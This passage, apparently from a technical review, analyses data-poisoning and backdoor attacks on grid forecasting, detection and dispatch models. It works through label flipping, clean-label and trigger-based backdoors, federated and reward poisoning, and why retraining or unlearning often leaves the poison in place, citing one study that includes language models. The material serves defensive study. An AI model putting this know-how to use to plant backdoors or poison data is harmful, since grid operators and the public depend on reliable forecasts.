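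Koh and Liang conclude from the formula that records with a high training loss have more influence, so outliers can dominate the weights. A record also has more influence if it pulls the weights in a direction in which the other records vary little, because moving that way barely raises the loss on those records. Load archives contain far fewer hours of extreme heat than of mild weather. By this reasoning, a few altered records from heat waves could greatly change a model's forecasts in the next heat wave, while barely changing them for the rest of the year.

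Koh and Liang trained an image classifier on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish to test how much damage a few altered records can do. It classified 591 of 600 test photographs correctly. For each of the 591, they searched for an invisible alteration to one training photograph that would make the retrained model misclassify that test photograph. They succeeded for 57%. Altering two training photographs raised the success rate to 77%, and altering ten worked for all but one test photograph.

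Those figures are for an attacker who prepares a separate poisoned training set for each test photograph. Koh and Liang trained only the last layer of a large network, so the calculation is close to that for a simple linear classifier. They expect the attack to become harder as the training set grows. A utility's archive may hold years of hourly records, but few may resemble any one critical afternoon. A defender can use the same formula to decide which records to inspect first.

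### Why the nested problem is costly for neural networks

The four-point problem is easy because a formula gives the trained weight directly. An attacker can substitute $\sum xy/\sum x^2$ for $\theta^*$, which leaves only the outer problem to solve. Neural networks have no such formula, so the only certain way to find out what weights a poisoned dataset will produce is to train on it, and the attacker may have to compare thousands of poisoned datasets.

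Influence functions offer a shortcut, but the theory assumes that training reaches a single lowest point of the loss. A neural network's loss can have many low points, and the one that training reaches depends partly on the random starting weights. Some attackers therefore optimize their poison against several networks with different starting weights, as Cinà and colleagues describe. Koh and Liang's influence estimates still correlated well with real retraining, at 0.86, on a small network that had not finished training. The size of the Hessian is another obstacle. It has one row and one column for every weight, so a network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing the matrix out by calculating only its product with particular vectors.

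Another method treats the whole training run as one long calculation and differentiates through it. Each training step is a function of the previous weights and the data, so the chain rule gives the effect of every training record on the final loss. But this calculation works backwards from the last step and needs the intermediate results of all the earlier ones. According to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), a direct implementation would need terabytes of storage even for a toy task such as recognising handwritten digits.

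They reduce the storage by saving the state of training only at intervals and rerunning short stretches to recover the states in between. For a run of 10,000 steps divided into ten parts at each level, this requires around 40 saved states instead of 10,000, but about five times as many training steps. They also had to modify the network and its training, because the gradients from standard training were often infinite or useless.

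On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, an attacker who could alter 2.5% of the training examples lowered accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best previous attack lowered it by less than one percentage point under the same limits. The attacker knew the training data and the training procedure. When Engstrom and colleagues used the same poisoned images with an unmodified training procedure, accuracy fell by 10 points instead of 14, so the attack did not depend entirely on the modifications.

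Three years earlier, Cinà and colleagues had called it unclear whether an attacker could seriously degrade a deep network by altering a realistic share of its data. The 2025 result weakens that doubt, at least for an attacker with this much knowledge. The computation required is probably also less of a barrier for many grid models than for image classifiers. A load forecaster can be small enough to train in minutes, so an attacker with a similar dataset could do many trial runs on a substitute model.

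Published attacks on grid models usually use an approximate solution, since an attacker doesn't need the best one to do damage. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) note that an earlier attack to raise a grid's operating costs relied on the mathematics of linear regression, so it does not carry over directly to Transformers, the neural-network design that many recent forecasters use. Their own attack, described below, searches over a set of adjustable options, and they do not claim that it finds the best possible poison.

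### Labels, inputs and inserted records

Poisoning attacks also differ in what the attacker can change. Zhang and colleagues list three points at which the data can be corrupted: when sensors sample it, when someone labels it, and while it is stored on a server. Each point suits a different kind of alteration.

The simplest poisoning attack flips labels, such as a theft detector's "theft" and "honest", and leaves the inputs unchanged. Choosing labels at random is easy but inefficient. Finding the most damaging set is an NP-hard problem, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. With 1,000 customers and 50 labels to flip, there are about $10^{85}$ combinations. Cinà and colleagues describe heuristics that find good combinations without trying them all. Experiments with random flips, like the quantum benchmark's, are therefore better evidence of how well a model tolerates careless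 labelling than of how well it withstands an insider who chooses which customers to relabel.

An attacker can also alter the inputs and leave correct labels in place. Researchers call this a clean-label attack. In image recognition, the altered photograph of a dog still looks like a dog and still carries the label "dog", so a person checking the labels finds nothing wrong. One method, called feature collision, adjusts the photograph until the network's internal representation of it almost matches that of a chosen target, such as a particular fish. If $\phi$ is the part of the network that produces this representation, $x$ the dog and $z$ the fish, the attacker solves

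$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(z)\|^2$$

with a limit on the size of $\delta$. The final layer then learns to call that region "dog", and misclassifies the fish. This avoids the nested problem altogether, but it works best if the operator takes $\phi$ from an existing model and trains only the last layer. Cinà and colleagues report that it is impractical for an attacker who doesn't know $\phi$ in detail, and that it may fail when the operator trains the whole network from scratch.

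"Clean label" means something slightly different in load forecasting. The label is whatever the meters recorded, and it can be accurate even when the temperature stored with it is false. The move from 4 to 3 in the four-point archive was such an attack. A utility that audited its own meters carefully but trusted the weather vendor's historical data would miss it. Agah and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which Liang, He and Chen altered the load data, the temperature data, or both, and found load forecasting vulnerable in all three cases. The same approach can also be applied to data that no meter produced. In *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025) perturb the training data of optimization proxies. A later section describes the effects.

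An attacker who cannot edit existing records may still be able to add new ones. Inserting a false record (4, 80) into the four-point archive, next to the genuine (4, 40), raises the weight to 620/46, or 13.5. Replacing the genuine record raised it further, to 15.3, because the genuine record was no longer there to counteract the false one. But an attacker who inserts a record can also choose an input that no genuine record has. A single record claiming 200 megawatts at ten degrees implies the same 20 megawatts per degree as (4, 80), but raises the weight to 17.7 because squared-error training gives distant points so much influence. An archive that accepts submissions from market participants or customers' devices is exposed to insertion even if nobody can break into it. Range checks would catch the crudest false records.

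### How a backdoor gets into the weights

A model with a backdoor can be accurate on genuine data and wrong when the attacker's trigger is present, because the trigger can have its own weight. Suppose the four-point forecaster has a second input $t$, a reading that is always 0 in genuine data, so the model is $y=wx+vt$. The attacker inserts one record with $x=3$, $t=1$ and a label of 0. Training can then fit all five records perfectly with $w=10$ and $v=-30$. The forecast is exactly right whenever $t$ is 0, and 30 megawatts too low whenever someone sets $t$ to 1.

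No test on genuine data can reveal the value of $v$, since $t$ is 0 in every genuine record. In a neural network, the trigger is usually a pattern spread over readings that do vary, and the network has enough weights to learn both the normal task and the exception. Training minimizes a sum such as

$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+\alpha\,L_{\text{trigger}}(\theta)$$

where the second term measures how far the output on triggered examples is from what the attacker wants, and $\alpha$ sets how much it counts. An attacker who can only add records controls $\alpha$ indirectly, through the number of triggered examples.

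Chen and colleagues' GridTroj attack puts a backdoor in a model that forecasts solar generation and other distributed resources for the coming day. The trigger is a small disturbance in the past readings that form the forecaster's input. The attacker first works out which hours of the forecast matter most to the operator's decisions. The attacker then searches the historical data for real generation patterns that would cause costly decisions if predicted for the wrong day, and adjusts them slightly to do more harm. Because the false forecast starts from a real pattern, it avoids obvious errors such as solar output at night.

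GridTroj alternates between training a trigger generator and training the forecaster. While the generator is fixed, the forecaster learns to be accurate on clean inputs and to produce the false pattern on triggered ones. The forecaster is then fixed while the generator learns to make smaller and more effective triggers. To link the trigger to the false pattern, the attacker poisons some days that already resemble the pattern and others that differ from it as much as possible. Using only the first kind would do little to make the forecaster respond to the trigger.

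Chen and colleagues call this a black-box attack because the attacker doesn't know the operator's model. But the procedure trains the forecaster and the trigger together, which a supplier who delivers a finished model is best placed to do. An attacker who could only add records to the operator's archive would have to run the procedure on a substitute model and hope that the operator's model learned the same association in training.

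A second backdoor design needs no false labels. Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, attack a fault detector on a simulated 123-bus distribution feeder. They add the trigger only to training examples of normal operation, which keep their correct label, "no fault". The detector learns to associate the trigger with normal operation, so when the attacker later adds it to readings from a real fault, the detector tends to report no fault. On clean data, the backdoored detector's accuracy was 0.84, against 0.87 for an unpoisoned one, a difference that an operator might attribute to chance. However, the attack assumes generous access, since the attacker poisons at least 10% of the training data, takes some part in the training and receives information about the detector's errors.

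### Poisoned updates and poisoned rewards

In federated learning, an attacker can falsify the trained weight directly instead of altering the training data. Suppose ten utilities jointly train the one-weight forecaster, each fitting the weight to its own records and sending it to a server that averages all ten. If nine honest utilities send 10 and a compromised one sends 60, the average is 15. The compromised utility can shift the average as far as it likes by sending a more extreme value, unless the server limits or rejects outliers. Checking the records would not help, because the server never receives them and the compromised utility's records may be accurate anyway.

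Agah and colleagues summarise a 2022 load-forecasting experiment by Qureshi and others in which several participants sent poisoned updates to a shared neural network. They note that federated learning reduces the effect of any single contaminated participant but gives attackers more points of entry.

Reinforcement learning has no labels to falsify. The software being trained, called an agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually adopts a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns more. Grid researchers have used it to set electricity prices and to reconnect lines. The agent's training data consists of records of what it did, what reward followed and what state the system reached next. For a policy $\pi$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

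$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $P$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$, and $\gamma$ discounts rewards that come later. An attacker can corrupt either half of this sum. Suppose a battery controller earns 5 for discharging at the evening peak and 3 for waiting, with the same prospects afterwards. If the attacker changes the recorded reward for discharging to 2, the controller learns to wait. They could leave the rewards alone and falsify the next state instead, so that discharging seems to lead to trouble.

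*Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) combines the two. The attacker intercepts the records on their way to the agent and looks for the smallest changes that make each action of a chosen policy appear better than every alternative by a set margin. The attacker doesn't need to know the agent's learning algorithm or the probabilities $P$, only which states can follow each action. Li and colleagues tested the attack in a simulated maze, which has far fewer possible states than a power system. The nearest grid example that Agah and colleagues report is a 2022 study by Gunn and others of an agent that sets energy prices to maximize profit. Poisoning that agent's experience could stall its learning, make it lose money or increase peak demand.

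## Why the damage lasts, and which kinds of retraining remove it

A trained model uses its stored weights to calculate every output. If poisoning has distorted those weights, the outputs can stay wrong after the attacker has lost all access, even when every new input is accurate. Evasion doesn't change the weights, so the attacker has to keep falsifying inputs to keep the outputs wrong.

If an operator retrains a load forecaster every 30 days, the model makes 720 hourly forecasts from one set of weights. An attacker who altered the archived training data once, before the last retraining, can distort all 720. An evasion attacker would have to falsify inputs throughout the month to do the same.

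Retraining can remove the damage from poisoning completely or leave it untouched, depending on the data it uses and the weights it starts from. In *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Haider, Nadeem and Rahman (2026) write that after a poisoning attack the harmful behaviours are "permanently encoded and persist through subsequent clean training", which is too strong as a general rule. Poisoning and evasion also differ less sharply than one would infer from the figure of 720.

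### False inputs that last

Evasion lasts as long as the attacker controls a source of inputs. A compromised temperature sensor could distort a model's forecasts for months if nobody checked it, and during that time the operator might be no better off than with a poisoned model. Because the model's weights are sound, it would recover once the sensor was repaired, whereas a poisoned model would still need retraining.

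Recovery isn't always immediate, because many forecasting models use past load as an input. In *Rethinking Federated Learning*, Manzoor, Shabiar and colleagues (2024) forecast the hourly load of one area of PJM's grid from five inputs: the load an hour, a day and a week earlier, and the averages over the past day and the past week. One false hourly reading therefore enters 168 consecutive forecasts through the weekly average.

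A false reading has little effect on most of the forecasts it enters. A reading that is 5,000 megawatts too high raises the weekly average by 30 megawatts, in an area whose load ranges from about 7,300 to 21,300 megawatts. The three forecasts that use the reading directly, made an hour, a day and a week later, could be badly wrong. After a week the reading is no longer among the inputs and the forecasts are right again, unless the reading has also entered the training archive.

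### Poisoning that harms only some outputs

Poisoning can affect only some of a model's outputs. A backdoor, for example, changes the output only when its trigger is present, so the attacker needs access again at run time. *Securing One-Class Federated Learning Classifiers Against Trojan Attacks in Smart Grid* describes such an attack on a jointly trained detector of false data, in which the attacker plants the backdoor during training and activates it later to hide falsified measurements. Until then, the backdoor is a vulnerability that the attacker may never use.

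Flipping labels can also harm a detector's performance on just one class. Paphitis, Georgiou and Konstantinidis built such an attack in *Machine unlearning in smart grids* (2026), and it relies on the operator's own retraining schedule. Kamoona, Koushkbaghi and colleagues describe how it works in *Robust Industrial Cyber-Physical Classification Using Neuromorphic Temporal Embeddings and Hybrid SNN–XGBoost* (2026). An attacker with access to the training data chooses one class, such as a type of cyberattack, and relabels some of its examples at random as other classes. The detector in service is unaffected until the operator next retrains it, after which it is worse at recognising the chosen class.

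Paphitis and colleagues call this machine unlearning because the detector loses an ability it had. Their attack is label-flipping poisoning. In most of the literature, machine unlearning means that a model's owner deliberately removes the influence of unwanted training examples.

Kamoona and colleagues report that, on a simulated 118-bus grid, flipping 10 to 20% of the chosen class's labels significantly reduced detection of that class but left overall accuracy largely unchanged. They repeated the attack on 78,377 measurements from a physical power-system testbed, flipping labels in the "attack" class. An XGBoost detector caught 98.2% of attacks when trained on correct labels, 93.2% with 20% of those labels flipped, and 55.8% with half of them flipped.

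The fall of five percentage points means that the share of missed attacks rose from 1.8% to 6.8%, yet the detector's overall score, its macro-F1, slipped only from 0.899 to 0.893. The score was even more misleading for a random forest, which also combines many decision trees. With 30% of the labels flipped, the forest's macro-F1 rose from 0.755 to 0.856 while its share of missed attacks increased from 0.6% to 8.5%. An operator who compared only the overall scores would have concluded that retraining had improved this detector.

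In these experiments, every detector was retrained from scratch at each level of poisoning, which gave no protection because the false labels were still in the data. Retraining more often doesn't help against this attack either, and it shortens the time an attacker has to wait for the model to learn the false labels.

### Refitting from an archive

The four-point forecaster from the previous section shows what each kind of retraining does. Its archive holds three genuine records, (1, 10), (2, 20) and (3, 30), and one whose label the attacker changed from 40 to 80. Training on this archive gives a weight of 15.33 instead of 10.

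Retraining from scratch on the same archive returns 15.33 every time. A neural network would have somewhat different weights after each retraining, but it would still be trained on the same false record. If the operator deletes that record first, retraining gives $140/14 = 10$.

Correcting the label to 40 would also give 10 and would keep the archive's only example of a four-degree day. In practice, an attacker might tamper with the hottest hours on record, and deleting them would leave the forecaster with fewer examples of the conditions in which a bad forecast does the most harm.

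Many operators would never find the false record, but a rolling window eventually removes it as old data drops out of the archive. With a two-year window and monthly refits, the operator trains 24 successive models on data that includes the false record. Its effect may not fade over those two years. If the weather follows the same pattern each year, every new record replaces a similar old one, so the weight stays at 15.33 until the false record drops out, then falls straight to 10.

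Retraining more often would not end the damage sooner, because how long it lasts depends on the length of the training window. If the operator refitted once a year, the poisoned record would enter only two models, but each would be in use for twelve months. A one-year window would remove the record sooner, but every model would then be trained on only one summer.

An archive that keeps everything never loses the false record, but genuine data gradually outweighs it. Suppose the operator adds $k$ further sets of the four genuine records. The weight becomes

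$$w=\frac{460+300k}{30+30k}=10+\frac{5.33}{1+k}$$

which is 12.67 after one set and 11.33 after three. The new records also have to cover the right conditions. It would take thirty records of one-degree days to correct the weight as much as one set of four that includes a hot day, because each record counts in proportion to the square of its temperature. By the same reasoning, a year of mild weather might do little to correct a model that someone has poisoned through its heat-wave records.

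### Continuing from the old weights

A warm start updates the existing weights instead of discarding them. It is quicker than a fresh start and lets the model keep what it learned from data that may no longer be available, but the model can also keep what it learned from poisoned data.

Suppose the operator continues training the four-point forecaster on the four genuine records. The gradient of the summed squared error is $60(w-10)$. With a step size of $1/120$, each update is

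$$w \leftarrow w-\frac{60(w-10)}{120}=w-\frac{w-10}{2}$$

so it halves the remaining error. The weight starts 5.33 too high, and is 2.67 too high after one update and 1.33 after two. Six updates bring it within 1% of the right value. In this case subsequent clean training does remove the damage, contrary to the strong version of the persistence claim.

The result depends on having clean data that contradicts the poisoned behaviour. If the operator has only a single one-degree day to train on, each update with the same step size removes one-sixtieth of the error, so halving the error takes about 41 updates.

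With a backdoor, clean data may not contradict the poisoned behaviour at all. The backdoored forecaster in the previous section was $y=wx+vt$, where $t$ is a reading that is always 0 in genuine data and the attacker's record had made $v=-30$. The gradient of one record's squared error with respect to $v$ is

$$2t\,(wx+vt-y)$$

which is 0 whenever $t$ is 0. However long the operator continues training on genuine records, $v$ stays at $-30$ and the trigger still works. Deleting the attacker's record makes no difference unless the operator also starts from fresh weights, in which case nothing in the data moves $v$ from its starting value, normally at or close to 0.

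In real neural networks, one weight usually contributes to many outputs, so training on clean data may disturb a backdoor by accident. Many training procedures also include a penalty that shrinks unneeded weights, which may weaken the backdoor further. But ordinary clean examples never trigger the backdoor, so they produce no error that would directly correct it.

The experiment by Haider and colleagues doesn't show how much damage remains after a warm start. They trained neural networks to control electric-vehicle chargers and solar inverters on a simulated 34-bus feeder. Partway through training, the attacker replaced the correct control settings with destructive ones for 50 epochs (an epoch is normally one pass through the training data). The poisoned networks then went straight into service, with no clean training after the attack. None of the recovery methods they compared was a plain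 warm start.

Their attacker also had unusual control over training. Besides changing labels, the attacker multiplied the size of the training steps by 20, repeated each poisoned epoch 50 times and switched off the part of the loss that enforced physical limits. Someone who could only edit an archive could not make those last three changes.

Manzoor and colleagues provide evidence on warm starts in load forecasting from a study of federated learning with ten participants. In each round, one compromised participant inverted the updates for some layers of its network before the server averaged the participants' weights. This raised the average forecast error from 1.4% to about 92%.

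They then varied how much training took place between rounds, keeping the total at about 1,000 epochs per participant:

| Epochs per round | Rounds | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 92.3% |
| 2 | 500 | 68.1% |
| 5 | 200 | 22.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 4.3% |

Manzoor and colleagues give two explanations. Fewer rounds give the attacker fewer chances to interfere. Longer local training on genuine data overwrites what the network learned from the attack, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The table doesn't show how much each contributes, because the number of rounds and the length of local training both change from row to row.

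Their first attack run, which appears to have used 100 rounds of two epochs each, had an error of 92.2%. The attacker had as many chances in that run as in the bottom row of the table, where the error was 4.3%, which suggests forgetting. The first run involved only a fifth as much training overall, but without an attack the model had already settled after about 53 rounds. The attacker stayed active to the end of all these runs, so they measure how well training resists a continuing attack, not how quickly a model recovers after the attack ends.

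### Removing known records exactly

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training examples from a model without retraining all of it. Exact unlearning produces the same model as retraining without those examples. Approximate unlearning is meant to produce a similar model with less computation.

Exact unlearning is easy for the four-point forecaster. Its weight is one sum divided by another, $460/30$, and the false record contributed 320 to the numerator and 16 to the denominator. An operator who had stored the two sums could subtract those contributions and get the corrected weight, $140/14=10$, without looking at the other records.

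Xu and Teng extend the idea to load forecasters with many weights in *Task-Aware Machine Unlearning and Its Application in Load Forecasting* (2023). They believe it was the first application of machine unlearning to power systems. If $K$ is the set of records the operator wants to keep and $\ell_i$ is the loss on record $i$, their basic method changes the trained weights $\theta$ in one step:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\Big(\sum_{i\in K}\nabla^2\ell_i(\theta)\Big)^{-1}\sum_{i\in K}\nabla\ell_i(\theta)$$

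In the poisoned forecaster, the gradients of the three genuine records add up to 149.3 and their second derivatives to 28. The step is therefore $149.3/28=5.33$, and the weight returns to exactly 10. This step is exact for any linear forecaster trained on squared error, but only approximate for a neural network, because the second derivatives change as the weights move.

A version that needs less computation reuses the second derivatives of the whole training set, including the records to be removed. Here they add up to 60, so the step is only 2.49 and the weight stops at 12.84. More than half the error remains, because the false record alone accounts for 32 of the 60. Xu and Teng justify this shortcut for cases in which the removed records are a small part of the dataset. But a few extreme records can account for a large share of the total, as the false one does here, so the shortcut may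 leave much of the error even when few records are removed.

They also question whether complete removal is the right goal, because malicious records can contain useful information and a forecaster may become less accurate without them. Their alternative reweights the remaining records to improve accuracy on a test set, and another version aims to minimize generation cost. An operator would need to be sure the test set was clean. If the attacker had altered it in the same way as the training data, reweighting could bring back some of the error the operator was trying to remove.

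Another approach is to prepare for unlearning before training starts. In sharded training, or SISA, the owner splits the data into separate shards, trains a model on each and averages the models' answers. When a bad record turns up, the owner retrains only the model whose shard contains it. The owner can also divide each shard into slices, train its model on them one after another and save a version before each slice. Retraining can then resume from the last version saved before the slice with the bad record.

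If one shard of the four-point archive holds the records at one and two degrees and the other holds those at three and four, the two models have weights of 10 and 16.4. Their average is 13.2, so sharding reduces the effect of the false record even before anyone finds it. Retraining the second model without that record gives it a weight of 10.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A SISA-based Machine Unlearning Framework*, tested sharding on a neural network that uses current measurements to find which transformer winding has a short circuit. They simulated 48 fault conditions and contaminated the data for one of them.

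| Shards | Accuracy with contaminated data | Accuracy after removing it | Retraining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 97.46% | 99.78% | 445 seconds |
| 2 | 95.69% | 99.05% | 222 seconds |
| 4 | 79.30% | 84.39% | 112 seconds |

Using two shards halved the retraining time and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Using four reduced accuracy by 15 points, even on clean data, because each model was trained on only 12 fault conditions. The owner would have to accept that lower accuracy every day to save five and a half minutes of retraining after an incident. Liu and colleagues expect larger savings on larger datasets.

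The contamination in this experiment was simulated electromagnetic interference in current sensors, although the paper calls it poisoning. Liu and colleagues also assume that the operator has already identified the bad data, and they group similar faults so that contamination tends to stay within one shard. An attacker could force the operator to retrain every model by scattering false records across all the shards.

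An operator who has kept old versions of a model can also roll back to one from before the attack and repeat the later training on clean data. For the charging controller that Haider and colleagues poisoned, this took 2 seconds, compared with 39 seconds for sharding. But, as they point out, operators may discover an attack weeks or months later, and by then the last clean version may have been deleted. The operator also has to know when the attack began, to avoid rolling back to a version that was already poisoned.

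### Approximate unlearning often leaves the poison behind

A common approximate method is gradient ascent, which changes the model's weights to increase the loss on the poisoned records. Training then continues on clean data to repair the model's accuracy.

In the four-point forecaster, ascent on the false record pushes the weight down from 15.33 towards 10. But the weight doesn't automatically stop at 10, because the false record implies a weight of 20, and the loss on it keeps growing as the weight falls, even below zero. The owner has to choose when to stop, and relies on the clean training that follows to find the right value.

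Gradient ascent and 1,500 epochs of clean training failed to repair the charging controller. The chargers drew 27 kilowatts on average in normal operation and 500 under the poisoned controller. After both steps they still drew 115 kilowatts, and the lowest voltage on the feeder stayed below its permitted limit throughout a simulated day. Full retraining, sharding and rollback each brought the chargers' draw back to 27 kilowatts.

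The usual measures did not reveal the failure. After gradient ascent, the error on clean data averaged 0.018 across the charging and solar controllers, close to the original 0.012, and the networks no longer reproduced the poisoned settings. An operator who checked only these two measures might have put the charging controller back into service.

Haider and colleagues fixed the problem by penalising physically impossible outputs during both the ascent and the clean training. The comparison is slightly unfair to the ordinary method, because the clean training after ordinary ascent left out this penalty, which the original training had included. Restoring the penalty at that stage alone might have produced much of the improvement.

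A broader test also found that approximate unlearning is unreliable. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) applied eight methods to image classifiers and language models, and gave each method the exact set of poisoned training examples. None could undo all the types of poisoning tested, which included attacks on general accuracy, attacks on particular examples and backdoors.

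One of their tests detects traces of poison that do no visible harm. They add random noise to some training inputs, record it and train the model. The noise hardly affects accuracy, but it leaves a faint correlation between the recorded noise and the model's gradients with respect to its inputs. If the model had perfectly unlearned the noisy examples, the recorded noise would correlate with the gradients no more strongly than newly generated noise. The test reveals when an unlearning method makes a model look clean on the deleted examples but leaves their influence in its weights.

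Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that these methods are not yet ready for practical use and offer little benefit over retraining. *MUBox* (2025) reports more mixed results for image classifiers, which depend heavily on the type of attack and its settings. For example, one method preserved accuracy on test images when 2,500 mislabelled training images had to be removed, but not when the number rose to 5,000.

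The main argument for approximate unlearning is that it avoids the computation of retraining, which is enormous for a large language model but often small for a grid model. Liu and colleagues retrained their whole transformer-fault network in under eight minutes. Kamoona and colleagues trained XGBoost in about three seconds on an ordinary processor, and a recurrent neural network in twelve minutes. For models like these, retraining from scratch is the better choice if the operator still has the data and knows which records are false.

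### When the operator finds only some of the poison

Identifying the false records is usually the harder problem. Suppose the attacker had doubled the labels of both the three-degree and four-degree records, to 60 and 80, which would make the weight 18.33. If the operator found and deleted only the four-degree record, retraining would give $230/14=16.43$. Deleting half of the false records would remove less than a quarter of the error, because only two genuine records would remain to counteract the other false one.

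Experiments on much larger models show the same problem. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, the attacker manipulated 1% of the training data, and removing 80% of the manipulated examples and retraining from scratch was not enough to remove the harm. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, explain that backdoors are hard to remove because the new model learns the trigger again from the poisoned examples that nobody has found.

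An approximate method can do better than retraining in this situation. Selective synaptic dampening shrinks the weights that matter much more to the known poisoned examples than to the rest of the data. If all the poisoned examples use the same trigger, the weights that respond to the known ones also respond to the others. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, the method removed one type of backdoor when the owner had identified only 10% of the poisoned examples. Schoepf and Foster's version cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

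This result is compatible with the failures Pawelczyk and colleagues found. A simple trigger creates one distinct response that a method can locate and suppress. But an attack that shifts how a forecasting model responds to temperature in general alters weights the model also uses on ordinary days, so suppressing those weights would probably damage its normal forecasts.

An operator can also work backwards from an error to find the poisoned examples. *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* starts with an input that the poisoned model gets wrong and estimates how much each training example influenced that output. It then alters the input in several ways. The influence of poisoned examples tends to drop sharply under these alterations, while the influence of clean examples does not consistently drop. Retraining without the suspect examples reliably removed three kinds of poisoning from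 image models. A grid operator would need at least one failure to start from, such as an unexplained under-forecast, but a backdoor causes no such failure until someone triggers it.

An attacker may also design training data so that removing it takes much longer than usual. *Hard to Forget* (2021) considers people who contribute such data and later ask the owner to delete it, which ties up the owner's computers. The attack works on approximate unlearning methods whose running time depends on the data.

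### What retraining does to evasion

Retraining can also weaken evasion attacks, because the model's weights may have changed by the time a false input calculated from the old ones arrives. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested this on general network traffic, not grid data. They retrained three detectors every day on a random sample of all the data so far, with no adversarial examples in it.

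The attacker had full knowledge of the three detectors, and attacks based on the current day's weights seriously reduced the accuracy of all three. When the attacker used the previous day's weights, every detector recovered to more than 90% accuracy. Attacks based on weights from two days earlier were no more effective.

elShehaby and Matrawy explain that an effective perturbation is closely aligned with a model's weights, and retraining shifts them. They acknowledge that this doesn't always help. Some false inputs continue to work after an update, and an update can make a model vulnerable to inputs that it previously handled correctly. An attacker who can keep obtaining the latest weights also loses nothing.

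The protection may be weaker for load forecasters. The simplified linear forecaster in the section on evasion had weights of 2,600 megawatts per degree and $-50$ per mile per hour of wind. If retraining changed them to 2,500 and $-60$, the most damaging small change to the inputs would stay the same, because it depends only on the signs of the weights. Hot weather will still raise demand after retraining, so the temperature weight should stay positive. A neural network's gradients are less predictable, but Chen, Tan and Zhang's attacks on Swiss load forecasters worked with gradients from a separately trained substitute, so they did not require the exact weights in service.

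## Experiments on forecasting and dispatch models

The harm a poisoned model does before its next retraining depends on what the operator uses it for. People and software use a load forecast to build a schedule of how much each generator should produce. An optimization proxy affects the grid more directly because it outputs the schedule itself.

The first experiments poisoned forecasting models. Liang, He and Chen (2019), in *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*, attacked models trained on data from a 2012 forecasting competition. They believed theirs was the first such attack to account for an operator checking the data for outliers. For linear regression, they derived a formula that estimates the new weights after each change to the data, so they could search through many changes without retraining. They used this result to build an attack on neural networks. The poisoned data corrupted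 the forecasts despite the outlier check.

In one poisoning attack that Zhang and colleagues review, falsified data on temperatures and past loads raised a load forecaster's average error from 5.22% to more than 70%. An operator who reviews forecasts daily would soon notice an error that large.

Billah, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Bi-level Poisoning Attack Model and Countermeasure for Appliance Consumption Data*, combined poisoning with false data injection to attack regression models that predict household energy use. The attacker falsifies readings on their way from the home to the server, then adds poisoned records to the training data. "Bi-level" refers to these two stages, not to the nested optimization described earlier. Billah and colleagues advise assuming that an attacker controls less than a quarter of the training data.

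### Three optimization proxies

Agah, Li and Mohammadi trained three kinds of optimization proxy for dispatch on 200 examples from a 200-bus test grid, and measured how much worse each became when the training data was poisoned. They note that operators often need to solve optimal power flow every 15 minutes. At that rate, a poisoned proxy could produce 96 bad schedules a day until someone replaced it.

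The experiment uses the simplified "DC" form of the problem, which ignores voltage levels and losses. Without the equations that determine the line flows, it is

$$\min_{P}\sum_i C_i(P_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i P_i=\sum_j D_j,\quad P_i^{\min}\le P_i\le P_i^{\max},\quad |F_l|\le F_l^{\max}$$

where $P_i$ is the output of generator $i$, $C_i$ its cost, $D_j$ the load at bus $j$ and $F_l$ the flow on line $l$. A feasible schedule is one that meets all these conditions.

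A conventional solver enforces the conditions, but an ordinary neural network may break them. The three proxies handle this in different ways:

- The penalty method adds a term to the training loss that discourages the network from breaking a limit. After training, nothing enforces the limits.
- In DC3, the network chooses part of the schedule, and the software calculates the rest so that generation matches load. It then moves the result towards the feasible region in a fixed number of correction steps, normally ten.
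- LOOP-LC, which Li and Mohammadi helped to design, converts whatever the network produces into a feasible schedule.

The attacker altered the recorded loads by up to 75%, so a load of 100 megawatts could appear in the training data as anything from 25 to 175 megawatts. Agah, Li and Mohammadi adapted the method from Chen, Tan and Zhang's evasion attack on load forecasts. They aimed to make the proxies schedule more generation than the grid needed.

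| Proxy | Optimality gap, clean data | Optimality gap, poisoned data | Feasibility gap, clean data | Feasibility gap, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty method | 0.114 | 2.204 | 0.06 | 29.95 |
| DC3 | 0.017 | 2.773 | 0.10 | 33.26 |
| LOOP-LC | 0.038 | 0.110 | 0 | 0 |

The optimality gap is the relative difference between the cost of the proxy's schedule and the lowest possible cost, so 2.204 is an average difference of 220%. The feasibility gap is the average distance from the proxy's schedule to the nearest feasible one. Agah, Li and Mohammadi give no unit for this distance, so it is hard to convert into overloaded lines or missing megawatts.

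DC3 had the smallest optimality gap before the attack and the largest after it, so an operator who chose a proxy for its accuracy on clean data would have picked the one that poisoning damaged most. After poisoning, LOOP-LC came about as close to the lowest cost as the penalty method did on clean data.

### Why LOOP-LC stayed feasible

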